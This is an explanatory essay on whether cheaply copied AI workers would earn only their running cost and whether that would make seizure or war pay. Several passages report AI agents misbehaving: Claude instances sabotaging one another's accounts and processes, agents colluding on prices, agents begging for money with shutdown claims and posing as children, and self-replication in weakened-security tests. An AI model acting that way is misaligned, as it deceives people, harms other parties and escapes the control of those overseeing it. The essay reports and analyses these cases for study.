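# Would an economy of cheaply copied AI workers be more violent?

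## The question and the ideas behind it

In a Malthusian economy, the number of workers grows whenever workers earn more than they need to keep going, which pushes earnings back down to that level. The name comes from Thomas Robert Malthus, an English economist who argued at the end of the eighteenth century that human populations behave this way. Some philosophers and economists now expect AI systems to fit the description better than people ever did. A firm can copy a program in minutes, and it has reason to keep copying as long as each new copy brings in more than its running cost (rented chips, power and upkeep). This could lead to a vast number of AI workers, each earning just enough to cover its running cost.

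Malthus counted war among the things that hold a population down, which raises the question of whether an economy of very poor AI workers would be violent. The useful comparison is with an otherwise similar economy in which AI workers earn well above their running cost. An economy full of AI could turn violent for reasons unrelated to earnings, and that violence would not be evidence for or against Malthus's theory.

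### Malthus's argument

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, Malthus started from a claim he thought obvious, that population always stays down at the level of its means of subsistence. He wanted to explain how this happens, which he thought nobody had properly examined. He published the first edition anonymously in 1798, put his name on later editions, and kept enlarging the book until the sixth edition in 1826.

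He describes a cycle. Suppose a country has just enough food to keep seven million people in comfort. They marry and have children, and the population reaches eight million before the harvest has grown, so each person has an eighth less food. Labourers also outnumber jobs, so wages fall just as food gets more expensive. Couples put off marriage, and the population stops growing. Meanwhile, farmers use the cheap labour to plough new land and manure the old, until the food supply has caught up with the larger population. Life becomes tolerable again, couples marry more freely, and the population starts to grow again.

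The Malthusian argument depends on land being a fixed factor, which is an input that nobody can expand quickly. If land grew as fast as the population, each new labourer could feed himself as well as the last, and incomes would not need to fall. Because it does not, better farming raises incomes only for a while, and a more inventive country ends up with more people who are about as poor as before. The lasting gain goes to landowners as rent, the income that owners of a fixed factor receive because it is scarce. So a Malthusian economy can be rich in total while nearly everyone who works in it is poor, and it may contain a good deal worth taking.

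Malthus's theory does not depend on war. He divided the forces that restrain population into preventive checks, which lower the number of births, and positive checks, which shorten lives through famine, disease or war. Of these, only war is violent. A society in which people marry late could live at subsistence in peace for generations.

Malthus's argument was a poor forecast for industrial countries. Farm output grew faster than he had allowed for, and families chose to have fewer children, so higher incomes no longer led to larger populations.

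### Why software workers might fit it better

That escape is much harder to imagine for software. A copy is another instance of the same AI model, able to do the same work, and starting one is a business decision, with no equivalent of a couple's wish for a smaller family. If a copy earns more than it costs to run, somebody profits by starting another.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) is about the moral standing of machine minds that might be conscious, but its economic argument does not depend on consciousness. Software can be copied quickly and exactly wherever there is hardware to run it, and firms will build hardware for as long as its output covers the cost of making it. Population changes that would take humans several centuries could therefore happen in a fraction of one human lifetime. If firms keep building until a copy earns no more than it costs,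 and natural resources start to run short, wages fall towards what Shulman and Bostrom call machine subsistence. Hanson, whom they cite, made a similar forecast in 2001.

Two details in their account are relevant to conflict. A machine may cost far less to keep than a human body, so a wage that sustains a copy may be too low for a person to live on. An owner who deletes one copy can also replace it at once with a fully trained copy of the newest version, whereas a human takes nine months to be born and then has to grow up and learn, so losing a worker, in a fight or otherwise, costs such an economy very little.

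Shulman and Bostrom add that population growth of this kind would make claims to public support "effectively insatiable". A subsidy that lifted each copy above subsistence would pay for more copies, as Malthus thought better harvests led to more children.

### How far AI agents had come by late 2026

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools as it goes. The supply of hardware for running agents is growing very fast. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models. It starts with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, calculates how many chips that memory allows, and multiplies by the number of agents one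 chip can serve. Since agents can run through nights and weekends, they would work as many hours as about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents.

These figures measure capacity. Li and Bye do not know whether demand will grow fast enough to use it or whether there will be a glut, which would lower the price of an agent's work the most. An hour of an agent's time is also not yet equal to an hour of a person's. On Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* page, Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham report that they gave frontier models open-ended tasks from Epoch's own work. The models were reliable on well-defined tasks but failed in the more open-ended parts, and these failures stand in the way of automating whole jobs.

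Some models can also copy themselves without a person doing it for them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could carry out the whole process in simplified tests with some security steps removed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks small models that can copy themselves onto small devices may be months away.

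Nobody has yet seen an economy of self-copying workers. For now, companies and their customers decide how many AI agents run, pay for the chips, and keep the revenue from the agents' work. An AI worker's earnings are that revenue, and the worker has no wage to save or spend.

### Violent conflict, sabotage and seizure

Talk of AI systems "fighting" over resources runs together several things that need separate names, because one can grow while another shrinks.

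Violent conflict is organised physical force against people or property, such as a militia storming a power station or drones bombing a data centre. Competition for scarce things usually involves no force. When two firms want the same chips, they bid for them, and the loser goes without. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper that Balazs Szentes presented at the National University of Singapore, describes an economy of machines in which market prices allocate scarce resources. It relies on a well-known theorem of welfare economics, which shows that prices can coordinate self-interested agents even when their aims conflict sharply. It then examines when market forces would also contain the spread of machines whose code has changed slightly. But the theorem assumes that nobody can get things without paying for them, and much of the dispute is about whether that would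 still hold among very poor agents.

Sabotage is the disabling or deletion of AI agents. SecurityWeek described a clear example, an Anthropic experiment in which researchers started three instances of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, and told each to rewrite one shared program in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Within four hours each was treating the others as deliberate obstacles, and they were disabling one another's accounts and running scripts that hunted down rival processes. Nobody was hurt. The agents had incompatible instructions but were not poor, so the experiment shows that copies of one model can turn on each other but provides little evidence about the effects of scarcity.

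Agents can also compete hard without sabotage. In the online job markets that *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) considers, a single successful agent can take many jobs from its rivals at once because it is easy to copy, and a big enough lead in reputation could give it a monopoly.

Another reason to leave sabotage out of the count of violence is that counting deletions could make a peaceful, well-ordered market look extremely violent. Shulman and Bostrom think economic pressure could lead owners to erase outdated minds very often. Those deletions may matter a great deal morally if digital minds can be harmed, but they would not be war.

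Seizure is effort spent taking or defending resources instead of producing anything. Economists call it appropriative competition, and it may or may not be violent. It includes robbery, guarding a gate, suing over who owns a mine, and hacking someone else's machines to run programs on them. Agents that need resources don't have to seize them. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, reported a flood of messages in which AI agents beg for $20, saying they will soon be shut down. It is unclear whether any of them really faced shutdown, but begging is not seizure. Some of the agents pose as children, which is closer to seizure because donors might not have given money had they known the truth. The simulated agents in *AI Agent Economics* (2026), which need energy to keep running, began producing and trading without being told to.

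### Who might do the fighting

An AI agent could fight on its own account. Low earnings would push it to do so only if it cared whether it kept running, and it need not. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) distinguishes agents that serve their users from agents that pursue their own survival. When two agents that serve users clash, say over tickets to a popular concert, the conflict is between the people who sent them. Survival-driven agents would compete with humans for computing resources, economic opportunities and decision-making authority, much as another species might. If they earned only enough to cover their running costs, they would be under pressure, because one missed payment would shut them down.

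AI agents could also fight people for reasons other than poverty. *AI rights for human safety*, by Peter Salib and a colleague, compares AIs to rival nations when they pursue goals humans do not want, and warns of violent and catastrophic conflict between these AIs and humans. Incompatible goals are enough to produce that conflict, so it could happen even in an economy where every AI worker was well paid.

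The people and firms that own AI agents need not become poor when each copy earns less, particularly if they also own chips or energy sites and collect the rent. They have money to spend on force and could order their agents to use it. Their reason for fighting would be how much they could win.

Violence could also come from states, which already have armies, and from the people AI workers displace. If wages settle at a level that keeps a machine running but cannot feed a person, hunger would give people, but not software, a motive for violence. A government might then face unrest at home, or look abroad for land and energy to support its citizens.

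### The chain from copying to violence

For the Malthusian worry to come true, four things have to hold together:

1. Copying lowers what each AI worker earns to about its running cost.
2. Low earnings change the gain from seizure, so that taking pays better than working.
3. Someone has the means to act on that gain.
4. No institution stops them.

Any of these steps can fail. Earnings may stay up if demand for AI work outruns the supply of copies, or if whoever controls the best models limits the number of copies. Low earnings may not make seizure attractive, because workers who earn very little give up little by fighting but also own little that others could take. Workers may also lack the means to fight, since a copy that can barely pay for its chips has nothing left for weapons, and the owner who could buy weapons isn't poor. This mismatch between motive and means is probably the weakest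 point in the argument.

The best-known forecast of falling wages assumes that institutions keep working. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 17*, Bostrom's earlier book describes human wages dropping to around the price of the machines that can replace people, in a world with strong protection of property rights. This is a forecast of poverty, and predicting violence would take a separate argument for why the law would break down.

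Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four links has an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others. The whole chain then has about a 41 per cent chance of holding. But independence is doubtful, because cheap copying might lower earnings and weaken institutions at the same time. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) notes that today's institutions were designed for people, on the assumption that oversight at human speed is enough, and expects some of them to become agent-only where agents are faster or cheaper.

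## How copying could push AI earnings down to running cost

Customers get their most valuable jobs done first, so each extra copy does work worth a little less than the work before. Owners keep adding copies until one more would earn only what it costs to run. By then the earlier copies earn no more than the last one, because they can all do the same work and customers can switch between them.

### A worked example

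The numbers here are invented, to show how the mechanism works. Suppose an hour of an AI worker's time is worth $50 when 1,000 copies are at work, and that this value falls with the square root of the number of copies:

value of an hour = $50 ÷ √(copies ÷ 1,000)

With 4,000 copies, an hour of work is worth $25, and with 100,000 copies it is worth $5. If a copy costs $2 an hour to run, owners with 100,000 copies still gain by adding more. They stop at 625,000 copies, when the value of an hour of work has fallen to $2.

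If the running cost then falls to $0.50 an hour, owners start copying again until there are 10 million copies. Each copy earns a quarter of what it did before, but the copies' total pay rises from $1.25 million an hour to $5 million. AI workers could therefore earn more and more as a group while each one earned less.

Whether total pay rises depends on how quickly the value of an hour's work falls as copies are added. If that value were inversely proportional to the square of the number of copies, cutting the running cost to a quarter would double the number of copies and halve their total pay. Nobody knows how quickly the value of AI work will fall.

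The value of every copy's hour, from the first to the last, adds up to $2.5 million an hour at the higher running cost and $10 million at the lower one. In each case, half goes to the copies and half to the owners of whatever the copies work with, such as land, factories and energy sites.

### What a copy costs to run

Hardware makes up most of the running cost. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, servers account for 60 per cent of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre, which costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Spread over five years, without interest, the up-front cost is $7.6 billion a year, more than eight times the operating cost.

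This makes "earnings equal to running cost" a weaker claim than it sounds. When chips are scarce, their rental price rises until it takes most of what a copy can earn. The copy then earns only its running cost, as the theory predicts, but only because the higher rent has raised that cost, and the chip owner collects the extra rent. When there is a glut of chips, an owner who has already paid for them does better to keep them busy as long as each copy brings in more than its power and upkeep, so earnings can stay below the full running cost for years. The market was closer to a shortage in November 2026, when Epoch AI's *Our latest work* described demand for AI chips as still outstripping supply. It also put Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million for all of 2023.

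Meanwhile the computing needed for a given piece of work is getting much cheaper. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the fall from $2 to $0.50 in the worked example would take six to seven months. After a full year a copy would cost about 15 cents an hour, and the formula would give more than 100 million copies.

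The 13-fold figure averages over very different cases. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents, much faster than the average. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold a year, on a set of competition mathematics problems, to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. These estimates also hold the quality of the work fixed, but many customers move to a better and more expensive model as soon as one is available. This helps to explain how Anthropic's computing bill could grow so fast while each unit of work got cheaper.

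### Hanson's emulations

The economist Robin Hanson has been making the most detailed version of this forecast since the 1990s. It concerns emulations, programs that reproduce a particular person's brain closely enough to act as that person would. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagines an emulated contract lawyer deciding whether to let someone copy her. The copy would start without her possessions, spouse or job, but it could practise law. She agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough to make its life worth living. A lender might lend the money for the copy's hardware and take repayment from its fees.

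She keeps agreeing to new copies as long as fees are above the lowest income she would accept for a copy. If even a few lawyers think like this, fees for contract law fall to roughly the lowest that any one of them will accept, and copies of that person make up a large share of all contract lawyers.

Most people would refuse to copy themselves into poverty, and Hanson accepts that this would slow the fall in earnings for a while. But the people who refuse would make up a shrinking share of the population. Lenders would also seek out capable people who don't mind hard lives, because their copies are the most likely to repay. He does not expect emulations to become as poor as possible, because a copy that spends money on training or rest may earn more in the long run, but they would give up any spending that does not pay for itself.

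Earnings from today's AI models would fall to running cost sooner. A firm does not need a model's consent to run another copy of it, so reluctance to be copied can't hold the price up, and running cost is the price floor from the start.

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* puts the idea into a standard growth model. Investors can buy ordinary computers, which help human workers, or machines clever enough to replace them. They divide their money until both earn the same return, and from then on the wage for work that either a person or a machine could do falls as fast as the price of computers. With computer prices halving every two years and his other cautious assumptions, world output doubles about every 18 months. The same equations imply that the number of workers, counting machines, doubles in a little over ten months, so output per worker keeps falling.

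People might keep some jobs, such as waiting tables, because customers prefer a human. If those jobs kept 5 per cent of the economy's income, human wages would rise along with output, which would double every 27 months instead. This would not raise the machines' wages.

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, estimates that once a thousand people have been scanned, and a thousand useful tweaks to their minds are available, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its utilities. Four times the running cost would be a comfortable income for a program. A *Book review* of *The Age of Em* raised the question of whether Hanson meant 50 per cent above subsistence or 1 per cent. A commenter below it, apparently Hanson, guessed that 10 per cent was typical. At 10 per cent, a copy could save very little, even if the law let it keep its earnings.

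The economist Bryan Caplan wrote in an Econlib review of the book that some of its claims "range from speculative to insane". But he thinks that the Malthusian model, which he considers a colossal failure for biological humans, finally works once minds can be copied like software. In *What the Future Holds*, he says he and Hanson agree that intelligent machines will vastly outnumber people and earn only their subsistence, while people will live well above subsistence because they own much more than their own labour.

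### Bostrom's crowded world

Chapter 11 of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* covers what he calls multipolar scenarios, in which no single agent takes over the world. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 17*, capital, including the AI systems, would earn practically all of the income. People who owned capital would become very rich, and those who owned none would need charity or redistribution.

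The chapter also explains how public support could lead to poverty, a problem Bostrom later described with Shulman. If every new digital mind can draw on a common pool of resources, the kinds of mind that multiply fastest make up a growing share of the population and keep multiplying until the pool runs out. Bostrom proposes making parents pay for their offspring out of their own funds.

Humans could end up poor too. *Superintelligence 18* quotes Bostrom's description of a majority who "eke out a marginal living on their savings" and cannot afford the anti-ageing medicine that exists. The summary's author thinks this unlikely, because anyone with some investments should do well as long as they don't lose their property to theft or trickery and the human population doesn't grow too fast.

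### Human wages and the price of computing

Most of the published argument is about what would happen to human pay, and it turns on the same question of fixed factors. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, asks what happens if artificial general intelligence, meaning technology that can do every job a person can, becomes cheap to deploy. He starts with a textbook production function:

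Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour and K is capital such as factories and roads. The exponents a and b are positive and add up to at most one. In a competitive market, a worker earns the extra output that one more worker would produce:

wage = a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ

Because a is less than one, adding labour lowers the wage if nothing else changes. The square-root rule in the worked example is this equation with a equal to one half and everything except L held constant. If AI systems count as labour, starting millions of them lowers everyone's wage. Barnett thinks wages could fall abruptly, because computing capacity doubles every few years, faster than a railway network grows.

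Capital would grow as well, so the effect on wages depends on the sum of a and b. If the sum is one, doubling both labour and capital doubles output and leaves the wage unchanged. Barnett compares this to adding a second, identical Earth. The two Earths would produce twice as much, and nobody on either would earn less. But the land on this Earth does not double. With a fixed factor like land in the equation, a and b add up to less than one, and wages gradually fall even if machines and buildings increase as fast as workers.

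Wages may fall slowly. Suppose fixed factors account for a tenth of the economy, so a and b add up to 0.9. A thousandfold increase in both labour and capital would only halve the wage, and doubling the technology level would undo that loss. The Malthusian result holds only if fixed factors matter a great deal, the number of copies is very large, or technology has stopped improving.

Barnett expects technology to stop improving eventually, because productivity growth of even 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10 to the power of 129, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He therefore thinks human wages could hold up or rise for many years after general AI arrives but eventually fall below what a person can live on, since an AI may need less. He guesses a one in three chance of this within 20 years and two in three within a century.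 He adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

Critics question whether AI should count as extra labour. Power looms also replaced weavers' work, yet economists treat looms as capital, and capital has raised wages throughout the industrial era. The critics expect AI to take over jobs unevenly and people to move up to directing teams of AI staff. They also expect demand to grow as prices fall, and the number of firms to grow too. Looms still needed people to mind them, so Barnett's argument withstands the comparison only if AI can do every job, including the new ones. The critics may well be right about human wages for the next few years.

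The critics' optimism, however, depends on AI workers being so cheap that almost anyone could start a company. Both sides therefore accept that the copies would earn little, and they disagree about whether people's earnings would fall too.

In *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, Restrepo (2025) values human work at the cost of the computing needed to replace it. If the computing needed to do an hour of a bookkeeper's work could earn $3 elsewhere, no employer would pay the bookkeeper more than $3. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing (he mentions producing energy and advancing science), from supplementary work such as crafts and hospitality. Computers eventually do all the bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work, but their pay cannot rise above the cost of the computing that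 would replace them.

In Restrepo's model, labour's share of national income goes to zero, yet total wages stay higher than they were before general AI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines a group of workers who move to a zone without AI and produce exactly what they used to. If they could earn more there than outside, the economy would not be organised efficiently. The proof assumes that only computing and human skill are scarce. If the workers in the zone also need land or energy, they have to bid against the AI economy for them, and total wages are no longer guaranteed to stay higher.

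Under Restrepo's assumptions, by contrast, the value of another unit of computing settles at a fixed amount above zero as computing grows, because nothing else is scarce enough to hold production back. Chip owners could therefore keep earning a good return however many copies were running. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude more generally that wages may rise or fall after full automation, depending on returns to scale, natural resources and the direction of technical change.

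### Progress and differences in skill

Better technology does not by itself keep AI workers' pay from falling to running cost. Suppose it doubles the value of every hour in the worked example, so that the formula starts from $100. With the running cost still at $2, the number of copies rises from 625,000 to 2.5 million, and each one earns $2 again. Malthus described population growth cancelling the gains from better ploughing in the same way. Progress holds earnings up only while demand grows faster than owners can add hardware. That could last for some time, since data centres take longer to build than programs take to copy.

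Skill would protect a copied worker's wages less than a human's. A good human lawyer earns more than a janitor partly because good lawyers are hard to find. In the passage Econlib quotes, Hanson points out that the best lawyer can be as plentiful as any other worker once anyone can copy her. He told Gizmodo that the wage for a job would fall to the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two good emulations to compete for the work.

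Suppose a skill costs $1 million to teach and each copy works 10,000 hours. Training adds 10 cents an hour to the wage if there are 1,000 copies, but $10 an hour if there is only enough demand for ten. Specialists in small markets could therefore earn far more than their running cost, but the extra would go to repay whoever paid for the training.

The owner of the best model can charge more until someone else has one as good, and such leads have been short. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best models anybody can download and run on a home graphics card trail the most advanced models by a year or less.

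### Limits on copying

Governments could keep earnings up by limiting the number of copies. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, prefer population controls to a world where digital minds get minimal resources and work as hard as possible until they are no longer worth their cost. Under one scheme they suggest, anyone who wanted to create a new mind would first have to set aside enough money to support it. They add that avoiding the outcome Hanson describes would take global coordination, because a country that limits copying loses business to one that doesn't.

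Limits on copying also give people a reason to cheat. If licences capped the worked example at 100,000 copies, each copy would earn $5 an hour and cost $2, so every illegal copy would make its owner $3 an hour. Hanson, who would rather let wages fall, makes this argument in a blog post, *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*. He says that when an emulation costs $10 a year to create but the market wage is $100, many people will be tempted to run hidden ones and force them to work, and that catching them could mean inspecting every object big enough to hold a computer.

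This argument is stronger for a few hidden copies than for millions, because a gigawatt data centre is hard to hide. A scheme that licensed only the biggest sites might keep most copies within the limit even if it missed many small sites. But the $3 would go to the licence holders, and the AI workers would be no better off unless the law gave them a share.

### Cartels

Owners could also agree to run fewer copies. In the worked example, a single firm that controlled every copy would run only 156,250 of them, because running more would lower the price it gets for the others. Each copy would earn $4 an hour, twice its running cost, and the firm would make a profit of $312,500 an hour. Hanson wrote in 1994 that families of copies might decide together how many copies to make in order to control prices. His forecast of falling wages assumes that there are enough rivals to prevent this.

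Anthropic tested a similar assumption in its August 2026 study of multi-agent systems. Researchers put three to eight AI agents into a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers of the same product each choose a price. In the textbook version, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so even two rivals should undercut each other until the price falls to cost. All the agents paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

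This is direct evidence against the step in Hanson's formula where two competitors are enough. The agents may have found it easy to collude because they were so alike. Anthropic reports that agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices, which would help each one guess what the others will charge. But similarity hurt the agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player is tempted to betray a partner although both do better by cooperating. They all settled on one strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which ruined their scores.

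The pricing game also had only a handful of sellers, whereas a real cartel would have to keep newcomers out. At $4 an hour, an outsider with an equally good model would make $2 an hour on every copy it starts, and if open models stay only a year behind, there would be many outsiders. A cartel of AI firms could probably keep prices high for long only if it also controlled the supply of chips.

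## When more workers make seizing land or hardware pay

Copying lowers what each AI worker earns and raises the rent on whatever the copies all need, such as energy sites. Taking a site by force therefore brings a larger prize (what the winner of a conflict gains control of) and has a lower opportunity cost (the income a fighter gives up by not working).

Acemoglu, Fergusson and Johnson's *Population and Civil War* (2017) puts these two changes into a small model. The fixed factor is land because they had poor farming countries in mind, but the algebra works for any fixed factor.

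### The gain from conflict

Each person does one unit of work and owns some share of the country's land, which may be zero:

income = w + s × R

Here w is the wage, s is the person's share of the land, and R is the total land rent, which is the output left after all workers are paid their wages. Wages follow the same rule as in Barnett's equation, so adding workers to the same land lowers w and raises R.

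Now suppose the country consists of two equally large groups, and one is considering an attack on the other. War destroys a fraction ρ of all output. The attacker wins with probability p, and the winner takes a fraction λ of the loser's land. If the attacker owns a share s of the land and the defender a share d, the attacker can expect

gain = (1 − ρ) × [p × λ × d − (1 − p) × λ × s] × R − ρ × (w + s × R)

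The expression in square brackets is the land the attacker expects to win minus the land it expects to lose. Multiplying by R turns this into income, and multiplying by 1 − ρ removes the share that the war destroys. The last term is the part of the attacker's present income that the war destroys. For an attacker without land, this is lost pay.

Attacking pays when the gain is above zero. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if a group is exactly undecided, population growth tips it towards war. (They also found more civil conflict in countries whose populations grew faster after 1940, and they put the failure to bargain down to a commitment problem.)

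### Two groups and one stock of land

Suppose one group owns all the land and the other owns none. War destroys 40 per cent of output. The landless group wins half the time, and when it wins it takes half the land.

In the simplest case, workers and landowners each receive half of output, however many workers there are. This is a Cobb-Douglas economy, the textbook form that Barnett uses for human wages, with both exponents equal to a half. Half of the workers are landless, so as a group they earn a quarter of output. War would destroy 40 per cent of their earnings, or 0.10 of prewar output. It would also cut rent from 0.50 to 0.30 of prewar output, so half the land would yield 0.15, and an even chance of winning it would be worth 0.075. The landless group expects to lose more than it wins, so it does not fight.

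That calculation doesn't depend on the number of workers. The square-root rule for AI pay splits output the same way, so the result also holds for 625,000 copies at $2 an hour and 10 million at 50 cents. If half the copies formed the landless group, they could expect war to win them $187,500 an hour and lose them $250,000 in the first case, and to win them $750,000 and lose them $1 million in the second. The expected gain is three quarters of the expected loss in both cases, so war is as bad a bet at the lower pay as at the higher.

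The picture changes when labour is a poor substitute for land. Count workers in millions and let

output = 2N ÷ (1 + N)

Output stays below 2 under this rule, so each extra worker soon adds almost nothing. The wage is 2 ÷ (1 + N)², and the rent is 2N² ÷ (1 + N)².

With one million workers, output is 1, and the wage and the rent are each 0.5. The landless group compares 0.075 with 0.10, as in the Cobb-Douglas economy.

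With nine million workers, output is 1.8, the wage has dropped to 0.02 and the rent has risen to 1.62. The 4.5 million landless workers earn 0.09 in total, and they would lose 40 per cent of that, or 0.036, in a war. War would also cut the rent to 0.972, so half the land would yield 0.486. With an even chance of winning that half, the expected prize is 0.243, which is now almost seven times the lost wages.

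Labour may also replace land easily. One such rule is output = (1 + √N)² ÷ 4, which again gives an output of 1 with one million workers.

| Economy | Workers (millions) | Output | Wage | Rent | Expected prize | Lost pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at the start | 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.100 |
| Labour replaces land easily | 9 | 4.0 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.150 | 0.600 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 9 | 3.0 | 0.17 | 1.50 | 0.225 | 0.300 |
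| Labour replaces land poorly | 9 | 1.8 | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.243 | 0.036 |

Wages fall and rents rise in all three economies, a pattern that is supposed to encourage war, but war becomes profitable in only one of them. Where labour replaces land easily, war becomes much less worthwhile, because there are nine times as many workers and each still earns a decent wage.

This seems to clash with the proof that population growth always tips an undecided group towards war, because the two rest on different assumptions. The proof keeps each person's share of the land the same as the population grows, whereas the table keeps each group's share the same, so a bigger group has to split its winnings among more people. The table's assumption seems more natural for a group that multiplies on a fixed territory.

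Whether war is profitable in the Cobb-Douglas economy also depends on what it destroys. *Population and Conflict* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and Johnson 2020), the published version of the paper, changes the formula so that war reduces each side's labour income by a share and leaves rent untouched. An even chance of half the land is then worth 0.125 of output, more than the 0.10 lost in labour income, so war is profitable. But this is true with either one million or nine million workers, so the number of workers still makes no difference.

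### The fixed factor's share of income

The three economies differ in how much of their income goes to land. With the 2017 formula and the numbers above, war becomes profitable once land's share of output exceeds 57 per cent. With the 2020 formula, the threshold is 44 per cent. In the economy where labour is a poor substitute for land, land's share is N ÷ (1 + N), where N is the number of workers in millions, so it rises from 50 per cent with one million workers to 90 per cent with nine million.

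These thresholds come from invented odds and are not forecasts. If war destroyed a tenth of output instead of 40 per cent, the 2017 threshold would be about 18 per cent. Many developing countries are already above that. Weil and Wilde, in *How Relevant is Malthus for Economic Development Today?*, put the share of natural resources in their income at 30 per cent. Most of these countries are not at war over land at any given moment, which suggests that the formula leaves out much that keeps people peaceful.

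The same rule lets us compare a Malthusian economy with one that pays its workers well. Suppose a million AI workers cost 0.02 to run. Where labour is a poor substitute for land, owners keep copying until there are nine million, each earning only its running cost, and war is profitable. If a licensing scheme capped the number at one million, each copy would earn 25 times its running cost, and war would be unprofitable. In the Cobb-Douglas economy, owners would keep copying until there were 625 million, and war would still be unprofitable.

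Where labour can very easily replace land, the wage never falls below 0.25, so copying never brings earnings down to 0.02. The Malthusian argument therefore fails at its first step, before it reaches the question of war.

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily producers can replace one input with another. Crowding raises the fixed factor's share of income when the elasticity is below one, lowers it when the elasticity is above one, and leaves it unchanged at one. The economies in the table have elasticities of 2, 1 and 0.5.

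Wilde (2013), in *How Substitutable are Fixed Factors in Production?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between land and other inputs in England before the Industrial Revolution. Plagues killed many workers at times that had little to do with farming, so he could use their timing to see how output and incomes responded when labour became scarce. He found an elasticity significantly below one, so pre-industrial England was probably closer to the dangerous row of the table than to the Cobb-Douglas row.

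Modern economies look different in Weil and Wilde's comparison of countries, which gives an elasticity of about two. That agrees with an older estimate they cite for the United States between 1909 and 1958. But their evidence is weaker than this agreement suggests, since one version of their estimate was minus 13, an impossible value. They also assume that rich and poor countries differ mainly in how much machinery, skill and similar inputs they have built up. For some resources, though, they think the point is obvious. Nigeria would pump about as much oil with half or twice as many people, so extra Nigerians do not raise the oil rent.

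Nobody has measured the elasticity of substitution between AI workers and the hardware and energy they depend on. Over a few months it is probably low, because a program can't run without a chip and electricity. Over ten years it could be much higher, since firms can build power stations in new places and design chips that need less power. The risk of seizure might therefore be greatest during a sudden surge in copies, then fall as construction catches up.

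### Technology and ownership

Acemoglu and colleagues stress that population growth does not cause conflict by itself, and that the effect disappears if technology improves in step. The kind of improvement matters. Suppose farmers in the crowded economy learn to make each acre do the work of nine. Nine million workers then produce 9, the wage returns to 0.5, land's share falls back to a half, and war is no longer profitable. But an improvement that only doubles wages and rents doubles both the prize and the lost pay, so a group that was undecided about war stays undecided, as Acemoglu and colleagues note in the published version.

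Scarcity can encourage the helpful kind of progress, which saves the scarce resource. In England, Wilde found that doubling population density from its 1500 level made land-saving techniques improve 0.22 percentage points a year faster than labour-saving ones. That lead grows to about 25 per cent after a century, which is much too slow to offset a ninefold rise in the number of workers.

Software improves faster. The cost of a given piece of AI work falls 13-fold each year, which lets one chip do far more and eases a shortage of chips, much as better farming eased a shortage of land. But it also encourages people to run more copies, which will compete for whatever else is scarce.

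Spreading land ownership can do as much as technology to remove the incentive to attack. If the landless group in the crowded economy is given a fifth of the land, its expected prize drops from 0.243 to 0.146, because it has less to win and now has land to lose. The damage it would suffer from war rises from 0.036 to 0.166, because war would also destroy part of its own rent. Attacking is no longer worthwhile, although the wage is still only 0.02.

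The same reasoning makes rich owners cautious towards one another. If two groups each own half the land, an attacker certain to win gains 15 per cent of the total rent but loses at least 20 per cent of it through the destruction. This caution depends on war reducing the attacker's own rent. Under the 2020 formula, in which war doesn't affect rent, a group certain to win would attack once land's share of output exceeded 44 per cent. A firm with many energy sites and a strong private army might well think it could keep the war away from its own sites.

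### Theft by individuals

Much seizure involves no armies. Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2008), in *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals*, consider workers who choose one by one between a job and stealing. They go on switching until both pay the same, and that condition simplifies to:

fraction of income stolen = labour's share of income × fraction of workers who steal

Labour's share here means the fraction of income that workers would earn if none of them stole. Thieves get in one another's way, so each extra thief adds less to the total haul. For illustration, suppose that a fraction x of the workers can steal 0.1 × √x of all income. Then 4 per cent of workers steal if labour's share is 50 per cent, and 16 per cent steal if it falls to 25 per cent. A larger workforce doesn't change the fraction who steal as long as labour's share stays the same, which matches the Cobb-Douglas result for war.

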